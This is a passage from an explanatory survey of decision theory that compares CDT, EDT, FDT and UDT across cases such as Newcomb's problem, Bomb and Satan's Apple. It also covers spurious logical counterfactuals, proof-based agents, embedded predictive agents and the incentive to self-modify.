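- those that the rule itself ranks highest from that perspective

The rule is self-recommending from that perspective if everything in the first group is also in the second.

No rule should pass this test from every perspective. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads but expects to forget this before she can bet on it. EDT may then rank always betting on heads above following EDT when she will no longer know the result. Someone who values everyone's happiness, but expects to end up valuing only money, would prefer to be an agent who goes on promoting happiness. EDT tells Meacham's alcoholic to stay away from the bar, yet it ranks going there and staying sober higher. Meacham considers all these failures harmless because they come from the agent's memory, goals or willpower.

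He therefore considers only agents who expect to update properly on evidence, keep the same utilities and almost certainly follow their decision rule. Even for these agents, EDT fails to recommend itself in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and CDT fails to do so in Satan's Apple, because each theory ranks another strategy above its own.

A rule that ranked all strategies as equal would recommend itself from every perspective but be useless, so passing the test doesn't make a rule good. If a rule fails the test, its advice about single acts conflicts with its own ranking of strategies. Meacham treats this conflict as a reason to look for alternatives, to be weighed against the rule's merits.

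### Blaming the inability to bind oneself

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who devised Satan's Apple, don't think it counts against the standard theories. Eve loses Eden only because she can't bind herself to stop, and in their view some situations "exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham generalises this as the Binding Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against it.

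The principle would excuse CDT for Satan's Apple, since Eve could bind herself to a finite number of pieces. It would also excuse EDT for its losses with transparent boxes and in Arntzenius's baseball bets, where the evidential agent finishes about $7 down and the causal agent $7 up. Before the predictor announces anything, EDT agrees with CDT about how to bet:

- Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70 a game
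- Red Sox: 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70 a game

An evidential agent would therefore pay up to $14 before the series to be sure of betting like a causal one.

Causal agents also run into trouble in a case that Meacham adapts from Reed Richter. A man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall. Death has predicted which city the man will choose and is waiting there. If the man is in neither city by dark, jackals will eat him, a worse fate than meeting Death. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wastes four hours like this, growing tired and thirsty. He can foresee all of it, so he would bind himself to one city at the start if he could.

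Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with an earlier defence of CDT. Some philosophers said that the man's indecision is no fault in the theory, because he could decide by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. But a man with such a coin faces a different problem, since he has a 50% chance of survival and the original man has almost none. Omniscience would help him too, but nobody excuses a rule's bad advice because an omniscient agent would have done well. The ability to bind herself would likewise give Eve options that she didn't have.

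A plausible weaker principle is that we shouldn't blame a rule for failing to avoid a bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help the standard theories, because other rules do avoid these results, and Meacham's cohesive rule at least permits Eve to stop.

Schwarz is more sympathetic to the defence. He has argued that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, and he is inclined to think they also need to be able to bind themselves. If he is right, Eve does badly because she falls short of the ideal, and CDT is not at fault. But people who lack these abilities still have to make decisions, and Meacham wants a theory of how they should make them.

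### Worlds that punish a theory's followers

For any decision theory, we can describe a world in which following it is disastrous. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, imagines a government that tortures everyone who accepts FDT. An FDT agent that foresaw this would want to change its theory. If a good theory had to recommend itself in every possible world, no theory would count as good.

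Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by limiting their claim to fair problems. Their definition, as quoted in *On Functional Decision Theory*, requires that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". The torture law is unfair because two people who would make all the same choices would fare differently if only one of them accepted FDT. Parfit's hitchhiker is fair because the definition lets the outcome depend on what the agent would do in the city, even if the agent never gets there.

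The restriction is reasonable, since an agent can't escape a penalty for its theory by choosing differently. But it can be hard to say whether a case penalises an agent for its theory or for its choice. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives an example called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure that having one would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, his father would probably have had none, so FDT recommends that the man have the child. A causal agent with the same father doesn't have a child and has a much better life.

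In *the omnizoid heighn fdt debate 3 contra omnizoid contra me*, Heighn replies that people in the case are punished for following FDT, not for what they decide. Omnizoid objected that they could have followed CDT. Heighn answers that this wasn't an option, because the only choice was whether to have a child.

The definition of a fair problem supports Heighn. A causal son who would decline to have children exists anyway, whereas an FDT son who would decline probably doesn't, so the same choice leads to different outcomes. The problem would be fair if each son's father had followed the same theory as the son. Most causal fathers would then decline, and few causal sons would be born. Judged by the sons' own preferences, FDT does better if we count the sons who never exist, and CDT does better if we compare only the living. The fair version therefore raises the same dispute as before about how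 to score agents that refuse blackmail.

### Is Newcomb's problem fair?

Newcomb's problem counts as fair under the definition as Yudkowsky and Soares understand it, but Schwarz objects that the verdict varies with the meaning of "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. The other cases in which FDT is supposed to win are also unfair on this reading. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he considers it tailored to FDT.

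Schwarz makes a related point with Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. He sees no reason to call this problem less fair than the original, since each predictor rewards a disposition.

The original predictor responds to the choice the agent is now making, whereas the demon responds to a choice in some other problem. The words "in the dilemma at hand" mark this difference. An agent facing the demon can't affect the reward by choosing well there. But the difference matters less to someone choosing a theory to follow for life, who loses about as much money either way. It also matters less to an updateless agent. If that agent gives both problems some prior probability, it counts the demon's reward when deciding what to do in the original, just as it has to count No-mega in counterfactual mugging.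 It can handle the Revenge without calling it unfair, but whether it takes one box then depends on which predictors it expected to meet.

The restriction to fair problems rules out torture laws and alphabetical predictors, but it gives defenders of CDT no reason to accept that a reward for being a one-boxer is a reason to take one box.

### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that FDT does badly even by its own standard, which is how much utility an agent achieves. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what state the world is in, and what each action would yield, should choose the action that yields the most. MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory must respect this principle, because such an agent doesn't need probabilities.

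FDT violates it in a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated you to see which box you would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe and have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

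CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill considers this recommendation far worse than anything the older theories recommend.

FDT's answer follows from comparing two policies. Let D be the amount of money you would regard as equivalent to burning to death.

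- Take Right: lose $100 every time
- Take Left: lose D in one case out of 10²⁴

Left is the better policy if D is below $10²⁶. If D were $1,000,000, Left would cost a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar on average. Someone who thought no sum could compensate for such a death would take Right even if they followed FDT.

Defenders of FDT compare the person who finds the bomb to a gambler who had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing a bet, lost it, and now complains that the bet was irrational. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* stresses that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill could accept all this and still say that a person who has found the bomb shouldn't choose to burn.

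Some readers have noticed that the note complicates MacAskill's objection, which works only if the predictor simulated your response to that very note. If the simulated person saw no note, you could adopt a policy of taking Left unless a note reports a bomb. The predictor would almost always forecast Left and leave that box empty, and if she made a mistake, you would take Right, pay $100 and live. An FDT agent choosing among whole policies would prefer this one, so it would take Right after reading the note.

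Others reply that you can't know whether you are the real person or the simulation, and that if you are the simulation, choosing Left keeps the bomb out of the box. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you are real. But if you can tell the difference, that might affect your choice, and the simulation would then predict it less accurately.

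Bomb has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Under the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, a hitchhiker who has reached the city should keep his money. Anyone who thinks he should pay has to reject the principle, even if they would take Right in Bomb.

Guaranteed Payoffs also conflicts with self-recommendation. Before the prediction, a causal or evidential agent that valued its life at less than $10²⁶ would bind itself to take Left, for the same reason that it would bind itself to pay the driver. An agent whose decision rule obeys Guaranteed Payoffs takes Right after reading the note, so the rule would not recommend itself before the prediction if it ranks strategies by expected utility.

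### The best act and the best disposition

MacAskill would drop the requirement that a decision theory recommend itself. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether their claim that FDT gets the most utility is about acts, agents or decision procedures. A theory can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a chess player wins by delivering checkmate, but plays better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, utilitarians think that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but learning that utilitarianism is true might lead someone to do less good, perhaps because they seem to use others as a means to an end.

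The second example is closer to Newcomb's problem than the first. Chess players need rules of thumb because they can't calculate everything. The causal agent has calculated correctly, but is poor because someone responded to the kind of agent it is. MacAskill prefers to apply CDT separately to acts, dispositions and procedures. It can then be best to become a one-boxer, and also best for anyone who hasn't become one to take both boxes.

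The 2026 essay by Bentham's Bulldog draws the same distinction with an example. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes you only if he expects that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. FDT recommends cutting it off when the time comes, because being the sort of person who would do so made you more likely to be woken. Bentham's Bulldog objects that you have already been awake for thirty years, and cutting off your leg can't make that any more certain. He grants that the disposition may be good to have, but holds that decision theory is about which choices are rational, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI.

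One reader replied that this wins the argument by definition. A defender of FDT can add that nobody can follow both pieces of advice, because an agent that will keep its leg when the time comes lacks the disposition that gets people woken. Causal theorists accept this, but they see it as bad luck for agents who can't bind themselves and don't think it gives anyone a reason to cut off a leg.

In 2026 a writer sympathetic to FDT proposed settling the matter by separating decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", which is about what to commit oneself to. Everyone agrees that it is better to have committed in advance to refusing blackmail and paying the driver. We could therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and then act as FDT recommends. Someone who did this would take Left in Bomb out of loyalty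 to their earlier self, without claiming that the choice is rational.

This makes FDT's advice easier to understand, and it resembles Parfit's view that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. But it works only for those who can keep such a commitment even when it means burning to death. A causal agent would also have no reason to extend the commitment to predictions already made, which is the limitation of Son-of-CDT. According to the proposal, this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough. That may be true, but a program can't rely on it if someone else has its original code.

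### Measuring how well a theory performs

Both sides say that their agents do better, usually without defining "better". Schwarz suggests comparing how well agents following each theory do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. By that test, selfish causal agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents, though he admits he can't prove that it is the right test.

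Sjölander complains that decision theorists announce that a theory gets a case right without naming a standard, and offers one based on the policy-maker who can set everyone's decision theory. The performance of a theory d is

E(U(d))

which is the average utility people would have if the policy-maker set everyone's theory to d. Sjölander makes two assumptions:

1. People have correct versions of whatever beliefs their theory tells them to use.
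2. A theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

Given both, he proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone choose the same act, which includes EDT. This result counters the use of average health to measure success in the smoking problem. Bentham's Bulldog points out that evidential agents should be healthier on average, because people who don't smoke are less likely to have the lesion that causes the disease. But making everyone follow EDT would only stop people from enjoying cigarettes, without removing anybody's lesion.

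CDT is not the best theory by this measure. Sjölander defines CDT and EDT using averages over the population, and adds a "personal decision theory" that tells each agent to maximise its own utility. Suppose that 60% of people would get 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and that the other 40% would get the reverse. Causal agents, so defined, all smoke and average 0.6. Personal agents who know which group they are in average 1. (Many causal theorists would say that CDT already tells people to use what they know about themselves, and Sjölander suspects that some have understood it this way.)

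In Newcomb's problem the second assumption fails, because a theory can affect the prediction as well as the act. Sjölander instead assumes that theories that lead everyone to the same act also lead to the same predictions. All one-boxing theories then perform equally well, as do all two-boxing ones, and which group does better depends on how strongly the predictor responds to the theory.

These two assumptions correspond to the two sides' ideas of what makes a decision problem fair. For a causal theorist, an agent's decision theory should affect the outcome only through the act it recommends, which excludes Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow the theory to affect the outcome through predictions of that act, provided that agents who would act alike get the same outcome.

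The measure sometimes favours mixing. Suppose that an agent that takes both boxes with probability p leads the predictor to forecast two boxes with probability p². With the usual prizes, its average winnings are

$1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − p²)

This is highest when p is 0.0005, where it exceeds the winnings of a committed one-boxer by 25 cents.

Sjölander provides the formal comparison of decision rules that Yudkowsky lacked in 2010. The comparison measures what would happen if someone installed a given theory, which is what Schwarz's engineer wants to know. A two-boxer can accept every figure and still take both boxes, because someone facing the boxes isn't choosing which theory to install.

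Neal takes a different approach and asks, in one concrete case after another, whether the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" has any force. He devises an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. She samples the population and puts a million dollars in every opaque box if most people take one box, and in none if most take both. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is, say, either 80% or 20%. An evidential agent that considers itself typical takes its own choice as a sign of what the majority does:

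- One box: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000
- Two boxes: 0.2 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $201,000

It takes one box. Yet if anyone finds a million dollars, everyone does, so the two-boxers in any population leave $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. Neal concludes that the taunt fails here and that people should take both boxes. He argues that the same is true of the standard problem when the predictor relies on statistics about categories of people.

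Sjölander's measure gives the opposite ranking in the impersonal problem if the policy-maker acts before the predictor takes her sample. Making everyone a one-boxer fills every box, so each person gets $1,000,000, whereas making everyone a two-boxer leaves each with $1,000. A single person who switches to one-boxing barely changes the majority and gives up $1,000. The best theory to give a whole population can therefore be a bad one for any member to adopt alone, even when we judge both changes only by their causal effects.

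## Can an agent ask what would follow if its algorithm gave a different answer?

TDT, FDT and UDT all rely on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if an algorithm returned an answer it doesn't return. If nothing definite follows from such a mathematical falsehood, the three theories don't determine what an agent should do, and they can't be defended on the grounds that agents who followed them would end up richer. The naive rule has a similar problem when a program applies it to a world that contains the program's own code.

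### The $5 and $10 problem

A program whose only goal is money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows how the program can end up taking the $5.

The program knows its own code and the code of its small world, which pays out whichever bill the program takes. It applies the naive rule by looking for mathematical proofs:

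1. Spend a long time searching for proofs about what each action yields.
2. If a proof shows that taking $5 yields more than taking $10, take $5.
3. Otherwise, take $10.

One would expect no such proof to exist. But if the search is long enough, the program always finds one and takes $5.

The trouble comes from the word "if". In mathematical logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If the program takes $5, then the sentence "if I take $10, I get $0" is true because the program doesn't take $10. "If I take $10, I get a million dollars" is true for the same reason.

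*Decision Theories*, a 2012 post about programs that compete in a tournament, compares two chains of reasoning that such a program could follow. With bills of $5 and $10, they are:

| Sound chain | Spurious chain |
|---|---|
| Prove "if I take $5, I get $5" | Prove "I take $5" |
| Prove "if I take $10, I get $10" | Prove "if I take $5, I get $5" |
| Take $10 | Prove "if I take $10, I get $0" |
| | Take $5 |

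Both chains are consistent. Once the program has taken $5, every line on the right is true. The third line is a spurious counterfactual, a sentence that is true only because the program doesn't take the action it describes. It therefore gives no information about what the action would lead to. A program can't prove a spurious counterfactual about the action it does take, because the first half of the sentence is then true, so the second half must be too.

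### Why the program finds the bad proof

This shows only that the bad chain is possible. To show that the program must follow it, *Embedded Agency* uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove a statement if it can prove something that looks weaker, namely that if the system has a proof of the statement, then the statement is true. For example, the sentence "this sentence has a proof" is true if it has a proof, so by the theorem it does have one. A consistent system can't use the theorem to prove every statement, because it can prove the weaker-looking claim only for statements that it can prove anyway.

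Let P be the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The program searches long enough to find it, unless it first finds another proof that favours $5.
3. Either way, the program takes $5.
4. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take $10, so the second half is true too.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

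Anyone who has the program's code can derive these steps formally, so step 5 is provable. By Löb's theorem, P is also provable. The program finds the proof and takes $5.

The program takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, and the proof is correct because the program takes the $5. More computing time doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake. Experience doesn't help either, because the program never takes the $10 and so never observes the result.

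### Repairs that don't work

*Decision Theories* explains that forbidding the program to prove anything about its own choice fails, because statements about arithmetic can encode statements about programs. The program could prove a seemingly unrelated fact about numbers that encodes "I take $5", and no program can recognise every such encoding of itself.

The program could instead look at short proofs first. This works in the simple game, where proving that taking $10 yields $10 takes only a few steps. But in a more complicated world the valid proofs get longer, while a spurious proof can skip the details of the world and stay about the same length. An opponent can also cause the error deliberately. According to a comment on the post, a contributor named Slepnev proved this using an opposing program that searches for one particular spurious proof until it finds it. If the proof exists, the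 opponent finds it and the first program acts on it, which makes the proof's conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the proof does exist.

A third repair is to have the program prove only how the other player's move depends on its own, and then read the payoffs from a table. The post reports finding no way to exploit such a program in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But someone has to supply the table, and spurious proofs about the other player could still lead the program to take both boxes or to defect against its copy.

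The problem remains even though real machines are never quite certain what they will do. A program that is 95% sure it faces this choice can apply the same argument to the cases where it does. Giving each action a small chance also doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs about the unlikely ones. Suppose a robot nearly always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because a damaged robot would do other foolish things too. If this is why it goes left, it may be avoiding the better path. Soares and Fallenstein add that, on the supposition that it had taken the better action, such an agent would pay a significant sum to be reset.

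The robot could instead sometimes pick a path at random. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what each path is like. But it then learns about single acts, and the learners that Bell and colleagues studied could settle only on taking both of Newcomb's boxes, even though they explored.

### A graph with logical links

FDT avoids the "if" of logic by having the agent set the graph node that represents its function's output. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar procedure for UDT, in which the agent sets the node to a whole policy.

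This works if someone has already drawn the right graph. A detailed description of the world would be in terms of molecules, with no single point labelled "the agent's algorithm". CDT also needs someone to pick out the agent's action from the physical detail, but for UDT someone must also find every other place where the same algorithm is running. The other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma might be a copy written in a different programming language, or one whose author has disguised the code.

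Finding all the exact copies still isn't enough. Suppose the other player does whatever the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs from the copying case, the agent should calculate:

- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

These figures require a graph with a source of randomness and an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the other player's move. But the other player is not a copy, so a search for copies would miss that arrow. The agent would then treat the other player's move as fixed, and would defect.

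In this case, the other player's instructions at least spell out the link to the agent's algorithm. Other players may rely on a rough model of the agent, or may run algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it. A complete method would have to determine how every other algorithm's output would change if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that nobody has a satisfactory method for this.

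### Searching for proofs about one's own output

Their second attempt does without the graph. The environment is itself a program, E, which calculates the outcome, and the agent is a program, A, which returns a policy. The algorithm looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the policies and check whether each has a proof of "if A returns this policy, E returns this outcome".
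3. Return the first policy that has one.
4. If no policy has a proof for any outcome, return the first policy in alphabetical order.

Soares and Fallenstein apply this algorithm to retro blackmail, leaving out the agent's chance to modify itself. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if no blackmail happens, −100 if the agent pays and −150 if it refuses after the virus is out. The algorithm starts with 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, since the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher's copy of A would also refuse, and the researcher would see this and not blackmail the agent. The algorithm therefore returns "refuse". Nobody had to point out the copy beforehand, because the algorithm identifies it in the course of the proof.

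These proofs use the same "if" that caused the other program's error, and the algorithm can go wrong when it evaluates a program other than itself. Consider a program that always answers "low" in a game that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". Arithmetic proves that this program never answers "medium", so it also proves that if the program answers "medium", the outcome is 3. The algorithm may therefore pick "medium" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein question whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" something else, and compare the program to a rock with "low" written on it.

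The problem disappears when the algorithm evaluates its own options. In the example of the two bills, the best outcome is $10, so the algorithm might first look for a proof that taking $5 yields $10. If such a proof existed, the algorithm would take $5 and receive $5, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, assuming that arithmetic proves only truths. The algorithm then finds the easy proof that taking $10 yields $10, and takes the $10.

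The earlier program avoided $10 because it had a proof that taking it was bad, and avoiding it kept the proof's conclusion true. This algorithm acts only on proofs that an option is good, and acting on a spurious proof would make its conclusion false. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing in 2014 that the algorithm, applied to itself, picks the best policy that has a provable outcome. A comment on *Decision Theories* mentions a related trick, "playing chicken with the inconsistency". If a program derives a contradiction from supposing that it takes some action, it immediately takes that action, so a consistent program can never derive such a contradiction.

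The algorithm also can't run on any real computer, because it must determine whether a proof exists, however long the search would take. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since their aim is to define the best policy, not to provide a practical method. A more serious limit is that many outcomes can't be proved, either because they involve chance or because other agents are themselves trying to prove what the algorithm will do.

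An agent can also lose by predicting too well. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, sees that he writes 9, and writes 1 because it can get at most $1. The person does better because he cannot simulate the agent.

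To handle chance, the algorithm would have to calculate expected utilities conditional on A returning a certain policy. If A doesn't return that policy, the condition may have probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein warn that this could bring back many of EDT's difficulties.

### What else would be different?

Many critics think these gaps cannot be filled. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, but only to derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. Anything follows from a false supposition about what FDT recommends if the same logic applies. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies that box B is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

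One could refuse to draw all these conclusions, but Schwarz argues that the agent's probabilities would then be incoherent. While making the supposition, the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. It would therefore be certain of the premises while rejecting what follows from them.

He also asks whether FDT would still have given the same answers to other problems if it had answered this one differently. An ordinary supposition concerns an event at a particular time and place, but a function returns the same output for a given input everywhere and always. If those answers would change too, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other situation.

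A reader of the post gave an example with three identical autopilots. They send commands many times a second, and a circuit carries out any command that at least two of them give. A causal autopilot finds that the other two will decide the outcome, so it has no reason to prefer the right command to a wrong one. An FDT autopilot supposes that all three give the same command, which seems to be what is needed. But the same function was running a moment ago in almost the same conditions. If the autopilot must suppose that the function gave a different command then too, this conflicts with its instrument readings, and the reader expected the plane to crash. Schwarz didn't see why it would, since one can consider a past that differs from the real one. But he did think it crazy to judge an act only by its consequences in a situation the agent is sure is not real.

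The objection applies to Newcomb's problem itself, because a predictor rarely runs an exact copy of the agent. When Yudkowsky uses an arrow with a probability of error, he assumes there is a fact about what the predictor's program would return if the agent's program returned something else.

We could try to supply such a fact by asking what the agent would expect of the predictor on learning that its own algorithm returned "both boxes". But this turns FDT into updateless EDT, which takes one box even when the predictor only looks at a gene that correlates with two-boxing, and gives up smoking in the smoking problem. We could instead let the agent consider only what its output indicates about other algorithms, ignoring genes and diseases. That fails if an algorithm scans people for a lesion and makes those who have it both ill and keen to smoke. The agent's smoking is then evidence about that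 algorithm's output, so the agent again gives up smoking for no benefit.

Defenders of FDT can reply that people often reason about mathematical possibilities without contradicting themselves. One common test for prime numbers uses randomly chosen checks, and a number that isn't prime passes each check at most a quarter of the time. If a number passes ten checks, we conclude that it is almost certainly prime, because a number that wasn't would have had less than one chance in 900,000 of passing them all. An agent that is still deliberating is in a similar position, since it doesn't yet know which output its algorithm will give.

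This answers the objection that nothing can be said about an output the agent won't return. But the test relies on a theorem about all composite numbers, so using it doesn't require supposing that a particular prime is composite. The agent's uncertainty also gives it only conditional probabilities, which reflect the link with the gene as well as the link with the predictor. FDT needs a reason to count the link with the predictor and ignore the link with the gene.

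Schwarz suggests a less exotic supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could easily be true, since some possible agents choose A. It would work well in cases where a predictor has examined the agent. It is less clear what the supposition would imply about a twin built separately from the same plans, because the kind of agent one twin is does not affect the other.

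### When are two programs the same algorithm?

FDT also depends on which other systems run the agent's algorithm. MacAskill questions whether there is always a fact about this. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that is like ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. If we enter 2 + 3, it shows −5.

This calculator may add the numbers and then reverse the sign, which would make its algorithm different. Or it may run the same algorithm and display the result in that country's notation, where positive numbers are written with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks the physical process doesn't settle which description is right. If so, FDT's advice could depend on how somebody chooses to interpret a machine's output.

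One reply is that the agent never needs to decide whether two algorithms are the same. If our calculator shows 5, the foreign one shows −5, whether or not we say they run the same algorithm. Suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin whose code is in a language identical to the agent's own except that capital and small letters are swapped. The agent can prove that translating a program between the two languages never changes the program's behaviour, so it can infer that if it cooperates, its twin will too.

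This is a good answer when such a proof exists. Proof-based UDT finds copies in essentially the same way, so this approach needs the same protection against spurious proofs. It doesn't help with a sibling, a later version of the same software or a predictor with a rough model, because the agent can't prove that any of them will choose as it does.

### Whether causal graphs have the same problem

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT relies on impossible suppositions too, because it has the agent imagine that its physical action changes while its decision function still returns the same answer. Soares and Fallenstein add that CDT is also incomplete. Some actions take more computing than others and might overheat the machine, but a graph that treats the action as a single node may leave out the transistors needed to predict this.

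The standard accounts of causation also leave something unexplained. Pearl defines causes in terms of interventions, but it is hard to define an intervention without mentioning causes. On Lewis's account, we consider the possible world most like ours in which the agent acts differently, but we have to judge which world that is.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that CDT requires us to imagine anything impossible. When we ask what would happen if you took one box, he says, we imagine that your decision function returns "one box", not that it returns "both boxes" and you somehow take one anyway. He thinks this is plausible even for Pearl's theory and certain for Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's.

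A defender of FDT can object that causal theorists face a similar difficulty with a program whose code and input are known, since it can return only one answer. To suppose a different answer, the causal theorist has to imagine a small physical difference, such as an altered bit in memory, and explain why it wouldn't have other effects. But such a difference is a possible event, and experimenters can test what follows from events of that kind by causing them, whereas nobody can change a mathematical fact to see which other facts change with it. Both theories rely partly on judgement, but FDT has much less to guide that judgement.

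### Treating one's own action as evidence

An agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what it expects to happen given that it takes a certain action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for agents that learn.

A standard learning agent has hypotheses about its environment, and treats its own actions as coming from outside. The embedded agents in this work have hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which predicts both what the agent will observe and what it will do. The agent calculates

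ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, a is an action and e is the next observation, which includes any reward. Each λ is a hypothesis about the universe, w(λ | h, a) is the weight the agent gives λ after h and a, and λ(e | h, a) is the probability of e under λ. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward according to ρ. Because the weights depend on a, the agent's own action is evidence about which universe it is in, and so about the other agents there.

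Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar program and gives these weights to four hypotheses:

| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 40% | 10% |
| Agent defects | 10% | 40% |

If the agent cooperates, the probability that the other program cooperates is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. Cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, the same as against the player who copies the agent 80% of the time. An agent that learned nothing from its own action would put the other program's chance of cooperating at 50% either way, and defect. The embedded agent cooperates without having to identify copies or draw logical arrows.

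Meulemans and colleagues also turn the question of whether two agents run the same algorithm into a matter of degree. They measure similarity by

S = log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

where π is the agent's policy, ν is its environment, including any other agents, and λ is the universe that combines them. S is zero if the agent considers the policy and the environment independent. In the table, both programs cooperate with a weight of 0.4, while independence would make it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so S is the logarithm of 1.6.

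The weights come from a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe each of two agents separately but only 1,100 to describe them together, S is about 900 bits, give or take a constant. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always links the agent's policy to its environment, whichever programming language we use to measure length, though the strength of the link in a particular case depends on the language. MacAskill could therefore say his objection still stands, since somebody has to choose the language. But the agent now needs only a prior, which any Bayesian agent must start with, and it can revise its weights as it observes how others behave.

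Meulemans and colleagues say their agents follow a form of EDT. They mention FDT as an important alternative but leave it aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting and not closely related to current prediction models.

They do solve one of EDT's problems, that P(o | a) is undefined for an action the agent is certain not to take. They require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent gives every possible history nonzero probability. Including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough.

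This makes the beliefs well defined, but not necessarily reasonable. If the robot is almost sure to go left, its expectations about going right come from the unlikely hypotheses in which it goes right, and those may be the ones in which its circuits are damaged. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. But the theorem covers what actually happens, so it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about a path the robot never takes.

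The agent's formula also treats a gene the same way as a similar program. If the agent's history hasn't already revealed whether it has the gene, smoking is evidence that it does, and the agent may give up smoking for no benefit. Knowing itself better could help the agent in this case, but not in evidential blackmail, where it still treats paying as a sign that there is no scandal. The agent also takes its observations as given when it chooses, so if it is a hitchhiker that has already reached the city, it keeps the $1,000.

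## Do the new theories remove the incentive to self-modify?

A hitchhiker that will keep its $1,000 once it reaches the city has a reason to rewrite itself while still in the desert. An updateless agent pays without rewriting itself, so it has no such incentive in this case. Showing that the new theories remove the incentive more generally requires a proof that covers a whole class of problems.

Researchers want to prove that an agent's design has a property called tiling. Demski and colleagues define tiling by dividing an agent into moments that each make one decision. One moment trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other, given the chance. An agent's design tiles if its earlier moments trust its later ones, so that the design repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

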